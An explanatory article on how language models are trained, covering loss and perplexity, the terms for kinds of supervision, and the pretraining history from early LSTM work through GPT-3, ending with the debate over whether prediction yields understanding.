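# From labelled data to self-supervised and weakly supervised training of large language models

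## How a language model is trained and what counts as a label

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train these models instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They give the network an example, measure how far its output is from a target, adjust the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap, and repeat this a huge number of times. Training methods differ mostly in where the target comes from.

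For a long time, labels came from people. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how a researcher would solve a problem by labelling training data and using it to train a classifier, a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. They date the change to 2019, when researchers showed that a model trained to predict words could often answer a question that a user simply typed in. Present-day models train mostly on text that nobody labelled for the purpose. Labels are used later in training and in far smaller numbers, and a growing share of them comes from other models or from programs.

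A label is information from outside the raw data that either gives the target output for a training example or judges an output. Examples include "positive" attached to a film review and a person's verdict that one answer is better than another. A gold label is one that researchers treat as correct and compare other labels against.

### Tokens, parameters and probabilities

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives each token an index number. Hashimoto, in *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, a Stanford lecture course, puts a token at about 0.75 words. The software usually keeps common words whole but splits rare or misspelt ones ("laern" becomes "la" and "ern"). It often splits words in languages other than English into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12 German words of an Einstein title.

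A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are weights, which the network multiplies by the values passing through it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The network outputs one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the network again.

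### Loss, perplexity and the gradient step

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model was. Language models use the cross-entropy loss. In its general form it compares two probability distributions, but in next-token prediction the correct distribution is trivial: the token that actually came next has probability 1 and all the others have 0. Every term but one drops out, and what remains is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Averaged over a text of *n* tokens:

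loss = −(1/n) × the sum of ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Take the sentence "She drank the tea", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gave these (invented) probabilities:

| Actual token | Probability given the earlier tokens | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| drank | 0.0625 | 2.773 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| tea | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 5.545, and dividing by four gives a cross-entropy loss of 1.386. Half of the total comes from "drank", the one token the model gave a low probability. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

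Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here *e*^1.386 = 4. It can also be calculated directly from the probabilities, whose product is 1/256, by taking the fourth root of 256. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million other words from the newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the preceding word had 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had 109.

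Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, because a model that splits text into smaller pieces makes more predictions, and many of them are easier. Lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on practical tasks but does not guarantee it.

To train the model, a computer has to work out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.0002. The slope, or gradient, for that weight is 0.2. A gradient step moves the weight in the opposite direction, so with a step size of 0.01, the program subtracts 0.002. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights by working from the output back through the network, and the program then updates all the weights at once.

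If the text continues "So long and thanks for all", a gradient step pushes the output score of "all" up in proportion to 0.56, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned it, and pushes the other three scores down in proportion to their probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. In the tea example, a run of steps that raised the probability of "drank" from 0.0625 to 0.125 and left the other probabilities unchanged would cut the loss to 1.213 and the perplexity to about 3.4. In practice the other probabilities change too, because the model uses the same weights to predict every token. An update that improves the prediction after "She" also changes the predictions after thousands of other openings, and some of those changes carry over to text that was never in the training data.

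### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model works through a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It always predicts from the true text, even when its earlier predictions were wrong. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but is an unreliable assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a well-known failure in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since a list of exercises could contain both requests.

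Fine-tuning on examples, also called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, is the usual fix. Developers continue training the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. They use the same cross-entropy loss but compute it only on the response tokens, with the instruction as context.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from a target text. A person, a program or another model scores the answers, and the update makes high-scoring ones more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers use reinforcement learning, or closely related methods, in two ways. In the first, a judge picks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. In the second, the model attempts problems with a definite solution, typically in mathematics, and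 receives a reward when a program confirms the result. Jurafsky and Martin count these as separate stages, which makes four with pretraining and instruction tuning. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

### Kinds of supervision

Supervised learning means training on inputs paired with labels made for the task. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* compares it to a student studying questions together with their answers. Sorting film reviews is a typical example, as is instruction tuning, where the label is a whole written response.

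Unsupervised learning uses no labels made for the task. Its classic use is clustering. For example, an algorithm can group a few thousand songs by how similar their measured properties are, without anyone specifying the groups in advance.

Like clustering, self-supervised learning needs no added labels, but it has a right answer for each example because the target is part of the raw data. In next-token prediction, the target is the token that follows the text so far. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, was trained to predict a random 15 per cent of the tokens, most of them blanked out, from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin say the method is called self-supervised because it needs no added gold labels: "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision".

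Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In self-training, one method Google describes, a developer trains a model on the labelled examples, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, moves the most confident predictions into the labelled set, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

Weak supervision means training on labels that are noisy, indirect, or made by rules, models or less able judges. In an example from Google's glossary entry on "proxy labels", a developer who has no weather records uses photographs of people with umbrellas to infer whether it was raining. This works reasonably well, but is less reliable in places where people also carry umbrellas against the sun.

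### Where usage conflicts

Authors disagree on these terms and have put next-token prediction in nearly every category. Hashimoto describes pretraining as scaling up *unsupervised* learning on the internet. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* rejects that word as "ill-defined and misleading", because a model predicting hidden parts of its data gets a great deal of feedback. Google defines self-supervised learning as turning an unsupervised problem into a supervised one using "surrogate labels", and classes it as a semi-supervised approach. *The illusion of unsupervised learning* (2020) argues that all machine learning is supervised.

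The sources agree on the technical procedure but disagree about what counts as supervision. The broad sense of "unsupervised", which includes self-supervised learning, has a practical advantage because it depends on whether anybody made labels for the task, which one can usually find out. "Self-training" can cause a less serious confusion. Google uses it for the loop in which a model's confident predictions become training labels, whereas Jurafsky and Martin use it as another name for self-supervision.

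The terms "weak" and "semi-supervised" are also used inconsistently. Some reference works treat them as synonyms. Zhou, in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, uses "weak" as an umbrella term for three types of imperfect supervision. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* lists them as incomplete, where only some examples have labels (the semi-supervised case); inexact, where a label belongs to a group of examples and not to each one; and inaccurate, where some labels are wrong. Other authors keep "weak" for labels that are noisy or indirect, as in the definition above. This narrow sense is more useful for language models, because having few labels and having bad labels are problems with different remedies. A developer with 1,000 careful labels can make up the shortage with unlabelled text, while one with a million labels from a careless judge has to work out how far to trust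 them. Collecting another million such labels may not help, and *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* warns that more weakly labelled data can even make a model worse.

### Five test cases

| Case | Where the target comes from | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word of a novel | The novel | Self-supervised, and so unsupervised in the wide sense |
| Sorting film reviews with a pretrained model and 1,000 labels | Raw text, then 1,000 human marks | Semi-supervised as a whole; the last step alone is supervised |
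| Ranking two chatbot answers | A judge's verdict on the pair | Supervised with careful human judges; weakly supervised if a model or a less able judge decides |
| A web page that happens to hold a question and its answer | The page | Self-supervised |
| A model rewarded for agreeing with itself | The model's own most common answer | Label-free reinforcement learning |

The novel is the easy case because its author chose the next word for readers, not as a label, and the word was in the raw data from the start. The film reviews show why a description should make clear whether it covers a single training step or the model's whole history. A developer who reports that 1,000 labels were enough is leaving out the vast quantity of text the model was trained on first.

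For the two chatbot answers, the label is a judgement that one is better than the other, though both may be bad. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a public set of such comparisons, in which somebody asked whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer contained the false statement that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. The rejected answer was just "Yes". Such comparisons still seem to help in training, provided the preferred answer is the better of the two.

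The web page is harder to classify. Jurafsky and Martin expect pretraining text to contain many natural examples of useful tasks, such as lists of frequently asked questions, translations, and documents with their summaries. Hashimoto shows an example from one large collection of web text, a page of interview questions and answers about a Java programming tool. During pretraining, the model predicts every token of such a page, including the questions, just as it would with a novel. If a developer copied one question and its answer into a fine-tuning set and counted the loss only on the answer, training on the same text would be supervised. The definitions therefore classify training by what developers did and why, not by how much human help the text contains. Whether unlabelled training is free of human judgement is a separate dispute.

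The last case is the hardest to classify under these definitions. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem eight times, and five of the answers are 42. A program rewards those five and not the other three. No person has judged the answers, and there is no hidden piece of raw data to compare them with. The method most resembles self-training, but self-training starts from labelled examples, and this method needs none for the problem. One could call the majority answer a weak label, since a model produced it and it may be wrong, but that model is the one being trained. If the right answer is 41, the reward still makes 42 more probable, and the procedure cannot detect the mistake.

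## Unlabelled text first, task labels second

Until about 2018, developers usually built a separate system for each language task, with its own labelled dataset and often its own network design. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, set out to improve six such systems, each with a different design. The question-answering system learned from more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, and it had special layers for matching a question to a passage. The system for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, learned from about 550,000 labelled sentence pairs and had layers that compared the two sentences. A team that moved from one of these tasks to the other had to replace all of the labels and most of the design.

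Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (often about 300) that each stand for a word, did carry over. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these lists from unlabelled text, so that words found in similar surroundings get similar numbers. Developers loaded the embeddings into the first layer of a new network. Howard and Ruder pointed out in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) that every layer above it still started from random weights. The network therefore had to learn how words combine from its labelled examples alone, for instance that "not" can reverse an opinion stated several words later.

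Embeddings also gave each word a single list of numbers, whatever it meant in a particular sentence. Peters and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "play" in GloVe included "game", "players" and "football". A network processing a theatre review therefore started with numbers for "play" that mostly reflected its use in sport.

### Pretraining the whole network

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, carried over every layer. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. They first trained the network on raw text, either to predict the next word or, as an autoencoder, to read a whole document and then reproduce it. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for a classifier and trained all its weights on labelled documents. The whole procedure is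 semi-supervised in the sense defined earlier.

Their main test was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training.

| Starting point of the LSTM | Error on IMDB test reviews |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 13.50% |
| word2vec embeddings, other layers random | 10.00% |
| Next-word prediction | 7.64% |
| Autoencoder | 7.24% |

The best earlier system had an error of 7.42 per cent. (Elsewhere in the paper, Dai and Le put the next-word version at 8.98 per cent, which would still beat the embeddings.)

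Part of this gain came from more stable training and had little to do with knowledge of language. LSTMs were hard to train on long documents, and when Dai and Le enlarged the network, training from random weights broke down. Pretraining prevented this. In sorting Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories, with 560,000 labelled examples, next-word pretraining cut the error from 13.64 to 1.50 per cent. But supervised training alone reached 1.32 per cent when the network was made to predict the label after every character instead of only at the end.

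Better evidence that the unlabelled text itself mattered came from a smaller dataset, 10,662 single-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. An autoencoder without outside text did not improve on an error of 20.3 per cent, and next-word prediction raised the error slightly. When Dai and Le added the IMDB reviews to the autoencoder's training text, the error fell to 18.6 per cent, and with 7.9 million Amazon film reviews it fell to 16.7. An LSTM given only word embeddings computed from Amazon reviews had an error of 23.3 per cent. A rival system trained on labels for 215,154 additional phrases did better still, with an error of 14.6 per cent.

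Ramachandran, Liu and Le (2016), in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, extended the method to tasks where the output is also text. For English–German translation, they trained one language model on more than a billion tokens of English news and another on as much German. They used the weights of these models to initialize the parts of the network that process English and produce German, then trained the whole network on about four million translated sentence pairs. On a standard test from 2014, pretraining raised the score from 21.3 to 24.0 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Pretraining helped more when labels were scarcer. On validation data, it added 2.0 points with all the sentence pairs and 3.8 points with a fifth of them. It gave no advantage when the language models were trained only on the text of the sentence pairs, without the extra news.

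### ULMFiT and ELMo

Two papers from early 2018 made pretraining practical for many more tasks. Howard and Ruder thought that Dai and Le's approach needed too much text from the target field, often millions of documents, and that careless fine-tuning erased what the model had learned. Their method, ULMFiT, first trains an LSTM to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, then continues the same training on text from the target task, and finally trains the model as a classifier on the task's labelled examples. To preserve the earlier learning, the last step unfreezes the layers one at a time from the top and updates lower layers more slowly than higher ones.

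ULMFiT cut the IMDB error to 4.6 per cent by averaging the predictions of two models, one reading forwards and one backwards. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000. Pretraining on Wikipedia helped most where labels were few. It reduced the validation error from 10.67 to 5.69 per cent with 5,500 labelled questions, but only from 5.52 to 5.38 per cent with 120,000 labelled news articles.

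Peters and colleagues were more cautious with ELMo. They trained two language models on about 30 million sentences, one to predict the next word and the other the previous word, and then froze the weights. For each word of a new sentence, ELMo combines the models' internal values into a vector that depends on the whole sentence, so "play" gets a different vector in a baseball report than in a Broadway review. Each task still needed its own network, and developers fed the vectors into the ones they already had. All six systems described above improved, making 6 to 25 per cent fewer errors. For semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom, a network with ELMo and 1 per cent of the labels did about as well as one without ELMo and 10 per cent of the labels.

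### GPT-1

OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, removed most of that task-specific machinery. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used a transformer instead of an LSTM. A transformer can use other tokens in the passage directly when processing each token, while an LSTM has to carry information forward step by step. GPT-1 had 12 layers and processed up to 512 tokens at a time, using only earlier tokens as context for each one.

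The team pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books. Complete books were important because they contain long stretches of connected text, whereas the corpus behind ELMo had its sentences in shuffled order. The pretraining objective was:

L1 = the sum of ln P(token | the *k* tokens before it)

Here *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model can see. L1 is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section with the sign reversed and without the averaging, so training tries to make it as large as possible. For fine-tuning on a labelled dataset, the objective was:

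L2 = the sum of ln P(label | all the tokens of the example)

To calculate the probability of a label, Radford and colleagues took the top layer's output at the last token and passed it through one new layer, followed by a softmax over the possible labels. They also kept some next-token prediction going on the text of the labelled examples, in the hope that the model would generalise better and learn faster:

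L3 = L2 + λ × L1, with λ = 0.5

Suppose a labelled example consists of the sentence "She drank the tea" and the label "grammatical", and the model gives this label a probability of 0.8. L2 is then ln 0.8, or −0.223. With the token probabilities used earlier, L1 for the sentence is −5.545, so L3 is −0.223 + 0.5 × (−5.545) = −2.996. A gradient step on L3 makes both the label and the words of the sentence more probable. Ramachandran and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of training, though with equal weights, to keep their translation model from forgetting.

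A model trained only on continuous text has no obvious way to take a pair of sentences or a list of possible answers as input. Earlier systems handled such inputs with special layers. Radford and colleagues instead rewrote the inputs as ordinary token sequences, with a start token, an end token and, where needed, a delimiter token between the parts.

| Task | What the model read | How it reached an answer |
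|---|---|---|
| Classification | The text | New layer gives a probability for each label |
| Entailment | First sentence, delimiter, second sentence | The same |
| Similarity of two sentences | Both sentences with a delimiter, once in each order | The program adds the two outputs before the new layer |
| Multiple choice | Passage, question, delimiter and one answer, repeated for each answer | Softmax over the scores of the answers |

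Only the new layer and the embeddings of the added tokens had to be trained from scratch during fine-tuning. Three passes through the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. The largest gain was on CoLA, which tests whether a system can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The record there, measured as a correlation, rose from 35.0 to 45.4. Among the tasks scored by accuracy, the largest gain was on the Story Cloze Test, where a system chooses the right ending for a short story from two options. GPT-1 raised the record from 77.6 to 86.5 per cent. On reading questions from middle and high school exams, it raised the record by 5.7 points to 59.0 per cent.

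GPT-1 did badly on RTE, an entailment dataset with only about 2,500 training examples. It scored 56.0 per cent on a two-way choice, where random guessing would score about 50, while an LSTM trained on several tasks at once had reached 61.7. Radford and colleagues suspected that training on several tasks would help GPT-1 too, but had not tried it. A shortage of labels cannot fully explain the low score, since GPT-1 set a record on a sentence-similarity dataset with 5,700 examples.

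To measure what pretraining contributed, the team trained the same transformer on the labelled data alone. Its average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9, and it did worse on every task. The average mixes different measures, so the individual results are more informative. On the similarity dataset, the score dropped from 82.0 to 30.9. On the largest entailment dataset, with 392,000 examples, it dropped from 81.8 to 75.7, so even that many labels did not make up for the lack of pretraining on books. On RTE, it dropped only from 56.0 to 53.8, because the pretrained model's score was already low.

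The extra term in L3 mattered much less. Without it, the average was 75.0, slightly higher than with it. Radford and colleagues concluded that the term helped on larger datasets but not on smaller ones, although it did help on RTE, the smallest.

"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" also tested the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, it added the word "very" to the end of the review and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. Scores on this and similar tests rose steadily during pretraining, which suggests that the model was learning parts of the tasks from the books and had less left to learn in fine-tuning.

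### BERT and masked words

Four months later, Google researchers outperformed GPT-1 with a different pretraining task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *BERT* that reading only from left to right limited the model. A person looking for an answer in a passage can use the words on both sides of a candidate answer, but GPT-1 could use only those on the left. However, a network that sees both sides cannot learn by ordinary next-token prediction, because the word it has to predict is already in its input.

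Their solution was to hide words and have the model recover them, as described earlier. If the training program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80 per cent of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10 per cent of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10 per cent. They used this mixture because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning, and a model that had learned to predict words only at masks might perform poorly without them. The mixture made little difference after fine-tuning. On one entailment task, BERT scored 84.2 per cent with it and 84.3 per cent with masks alone.

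BERT's second pretraining task was to judge whether one passage followed another in the source or came from somewhere else. A program made the labels from the order of the text, so this task was also self-supervised.

On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the larger version of BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8. The comparison is not quite fair, since this BERT was about three times the size of GPT-1 and had trained on 3.3 billion words, compared with GPT-1's 800 million. Devlin and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with a smaller BERT, about as large as GPT-1. They removed the second pretraining task and compared masked-word with left-to-right training on the same data. The left-to-right model did worse on all five tasks they report. The gap was half a point on film reviews, but 9 points on recognising paraphrases and 10 on finding answers in a passage.

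### Why conversational models predict the next token

Masked-word training was therefore the better choice for the tasks of 2018, though these scores are now only of historical interest. Chatbots are based on GPT-style models mainly because they have to generate text. A next-token model can produce a reply of any length by adding one token at a time, while a model like BERT outputs exactly as many tokens as it receives, which suits labelling a sentence but not writing a reply. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) left models like BERT out of its comparison for this reason.

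Next-token prediction also gets more training signal from a given text. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it computed a loss on every token the model processed, while masked training did so on only about 18 per cent. The practical advantage is smaller than this difference, at least for fine-tuned models. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT, a masked model, learned only slightly more slowly than a left-to-right model, and that its accuracy after fine-tuning was higher almost from the start of pre-training.

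A third reason is that developers began to use models without fine-tuning them for each task, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Wang and colleagues trained models of about 5 billion parameters (11 billion for designs with a separate encoder, the part that reads the input) on 168 billion tokens each, then tested them on tasks described in plain language. Straight after pretraining, the GPT-style model scored highest on a broad set of tasks, at 44.2 per cent, compared with 39.9 for a model with a separate encoder and 32.9 for guessing. This comparison excluded masked models because they cannot respond sensibly to such prompts without further training.

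The ranking reversed once the researchers fine-tuned the models on a large mixture of tasks. The best model was then one that had an encoder and had learned by filling in masked stretches of text. Since developers fine-tune every modern assistant on instructions, this result counts against the idea that models simply learn more about language from next-token prediction. But it does not show that masked training would make better chatbots, and Wang and colleagues warned that their best model might be unsuitable for open-ended writing.

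Developers can also switch between next-token and masked-word prediction. Wang and colleagues took a model pretrained on next-token prediction and continued its training with masked text. It reached a given masked-word loss with 30 per cent of the tokens that a model trained from scratch needed. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes a similar conversion, which used the weights of Google's Gemma 2, a finished next-token model, to initialise a model with a separate encoder.

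## Learning tasks from raw text alone

BERT and GPT-1 needed labelled examples of a task before they could do it well. OpenAI tried doing without any labels in GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that people often carry out tasks in ordinary writing. One page in their training data contained this passage: "I hate the word 'perfume'," Burr says. "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum'." If a model predicts "parfum" from the preceding words, it has translated a word, although nobody wrote the page as a translation exercise.

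A system for a single task estimates P(output | input). A general system has to estimate P(output | input, task), because the correct output for the same English sentence could be a French translation, a summary or a reply, depending on the task. Earlier researchers had often built the task into the network's design, but text can contain the task, input and output together, as in "translate to French", then an English sentence, then a French one. Any language model can then compute the probability of the output, because it is the probability of the last tokens given the earlier ones.

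Supervised training on that sequence would count the loss only on the French tokens, while a language model's loss covers every token. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore also predict the French ones as well as possible. Real training may not come close to that ideal. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

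### GPT-2

The team needed a large and varied body of text to supply such demonstrations. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was big enough, but much of its text was unintelligible. The team instead collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, the site's approval points. After cleaning, this corpus, WebText, held just over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. Nobody labelled the documents for any task, but Reddit users' votes helped determine which ones were included.

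GPT-2, the largest model OpenAI trained on WebText, had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1. OpenAI tested it without changing its weights, writing each task as the start of a text that the answer would naturally continue. This is called zero-shot testing because the model gets no training examples of the task.

| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
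|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | The passage, the conversation so far, then "A:" | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
| Summarising news | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences, 31.6 for the first three |
| French to English | Example pairs joined by "=", then a new sentence and "=" | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
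| English to French | The same | 5 BLEU | Slightly more for swapping word for word |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions with answers, then a new question | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |

F1 and ROUGE, like BLEU, measure overlap with answers that people wrote. The CoQA score was the best of these results, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. However, some of that score came from crude shortcuts, since GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage.

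GPT-2's summaries were poor and confused details such as how many cars had crashed. But the score fell by 6.4 points when "TL;DR:" was not added after the article, so the model had learned what usually follows that phrase. The translation scores surprised its developers, who had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. Only about 10 MB of French remained, some 500 times less than researchers normally used for translation without paired sentences.

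Larger models did better. The smallest version correctly answered under 1 per cent of the factual questions, and GPT-2 was right on 63 per cent of the few answers to which it gave the highest probability. Radford and colleagues still judged its zero-shot performance far from usable in practice. The term "zero-shot" fits some of these tests only loosely, since the prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples.

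### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) focused on those worked examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Loss had fallen smoothly as earlier models grew, and they expected larger models to be better at using a prompt as well. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered Common Crawl data. They used the term in-context learning for picking up a task from the text in the prompt, and tested it in three forms. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the model doesn't retain what it gains from the examples after the prompt is removed.

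Take this few-shot prompt:

```
Translate English to French.
green apple = pomme verte
black cat = chat noir
white wine =
```

The model receives one run of tokens, with nothing to mark the top line as an instruction or the next two as examples. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow the last "=". If the software draws "vin", the next step will probably give "blanc", and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the two steps. With invented numbers, and each word treated as one token:

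| Text before the answer | P("vin") | P("blanc") after "vin" | P("vin blanc") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white wine =" alone | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Instruction added | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction and both examples | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

On its own, "white wine =" could come from a price list or a cocktail recipe. The instruction makes French likely, and the examples make it even more likely that a translation comes next, without a comment or a definition. If the same list had appeared in pretraining, the last two words would have added −ln 0.80 = 0.223 and −ln 0.90 = 0.105 to the loss, and a gradient step would have made both more probable. In use, the model calculates its prediction the same way, but there is no gradient step. For multiple-choice questions, the testers compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

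| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best or typical trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 50.1% for a fine-tuned model, also without documents |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 81.5 F1 | 84.0 F1 | 85.0 F1 | 90.7 F1 |
| French to English | 21.2 BLEU | 33.7 BLEU | 39.2 BLEU | 35.0 BLEU |
| Restoring words with rotated letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% | None given |

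Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best supervised score for French. Even so, one example raised GPT-3's score by more than 12 points. A single sentence pair cannot teach a model French, so GPT-3 must have learned the language in pretraining, and the example helped show which task to perform.

In the rotated-letters task, by contrast, GPT-3 had to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably", an exercise that web pages seldom contain. It almost always failed unless the prompt included examples. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that it was learning the task from the prompt, though they could not be certain that the training text had no such puzzles. They left open whether in-context learning in general involves learning a new task or recognising one from training.

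*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* checked whether GPT-3 had memorised answers to arithmetic problems. GPT-3 solved 80 per cent of three-digit additions in the few-shot test, but a search of the training data for 2,000 of these sums, in two common written forms, found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. However, GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing, at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could hardly ever reverse the letters of a word.

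*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that researchers once cited the poor few-shot performance of earlier systems as evidence that people learn by quickly building models from prior knowledge, and that pattern recognition alone would not be enough. GPT-3 learned by predicting tokens, yet it was good at few-shot learning. Either completing patterns can do more than those researchers thought, or training on prediction had produced something beyond pattern completion.

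### The argument from prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, defended the second possibility in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To predict text well, a model has to capture the regularities in whatever produced the text.
2. People produced it, writing about a world, so those regularities include facts, reasoning, and the writers' feelings and intentions.
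3. A model that predicts well enough must therefore model these things, and can use them in other tasks.

To continue the sentence "The bill was £84, so the seven of us each paid £", a model can use grammar to predict a number and knowledge of restaurants to predict a fairly small one, but it has to divide to give 12 a high probability. The final paragraph of a letter of complaint depends on whether the writer wants a refund or an apology, so a model can predict it better by guessing the writer's aim better. Sutskever told Patel that a good enough predictor could also guess how a person wiser than any real one would act, by extrapolating from the people it had modelled. In a talk in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction the way to "operationalize understanding", which means giving a vague notion a measurable stand-in.

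OpenAI still holds a version of this view. In 2026 it argued that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later methods mostly bring them out. Part of its evidence was that a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics after its pretraining loss fell to about 0.76.

The argument is strong for a perfect predictor, because ignoring any fact that changes the odds of the next token increases the loss. Real models are imperfect, and their loss is averaged over all tokens. Getting the answer to a sum right lowers the average loss very little compared with getting spelling, grammar and common phrases right, so a model could score well while still being bad at arithmetic. The argument also doesn't establish how well a model must predict before it learns such tasks. Finally, it applies only to facts that affect the text. If two accounts of the world lead to the same predictions, the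 loss doesn't favour the true one.

### Can text alone give meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected that no amount of training on text prediction would teach a model meaning. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. These intents concern things outside language. If the training data contain only form, a learner has nothing from which to infer them.

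Bender and Koller's main illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It has no experience of life on land, but it is brilliant at statistics and learns to predict how one islander, B, will reply to the other, A. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus passes for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar-sounding messages. Then a bear chases A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't give her any useful help.

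In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. They argue that it should fail if asked to execute one. They concede that the code includes unit tests, which state the output a function should give for some input, and that a model might learn meaning from them. But they say its developers would first have to equip it to recognise such tests. This seems wrong for next-token prediction, because the expected output is a token in the file, and a model can lower its loss by working it out without being equipped to recognise tests.

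They also exempt models that train on reading-comprehension datasets, because such data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. This exemption is large because web pages contain many comprehension exercises with answers, an observation that was the starting point for GPT-2. A model trained only on form is therefore hard to find outside the thought experiment.

"Climbing towards NLU" also argues that, because people keep having new things to say, an octopus that learned language without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. GPT-3's arithmetic results count against this claim. Nearly all of the sums were absent from the training text in the forms the team searched for, so the model was computing answers it had not stored. A model trained to predict text can therefore generalise, whether or not one calls the result understanding.

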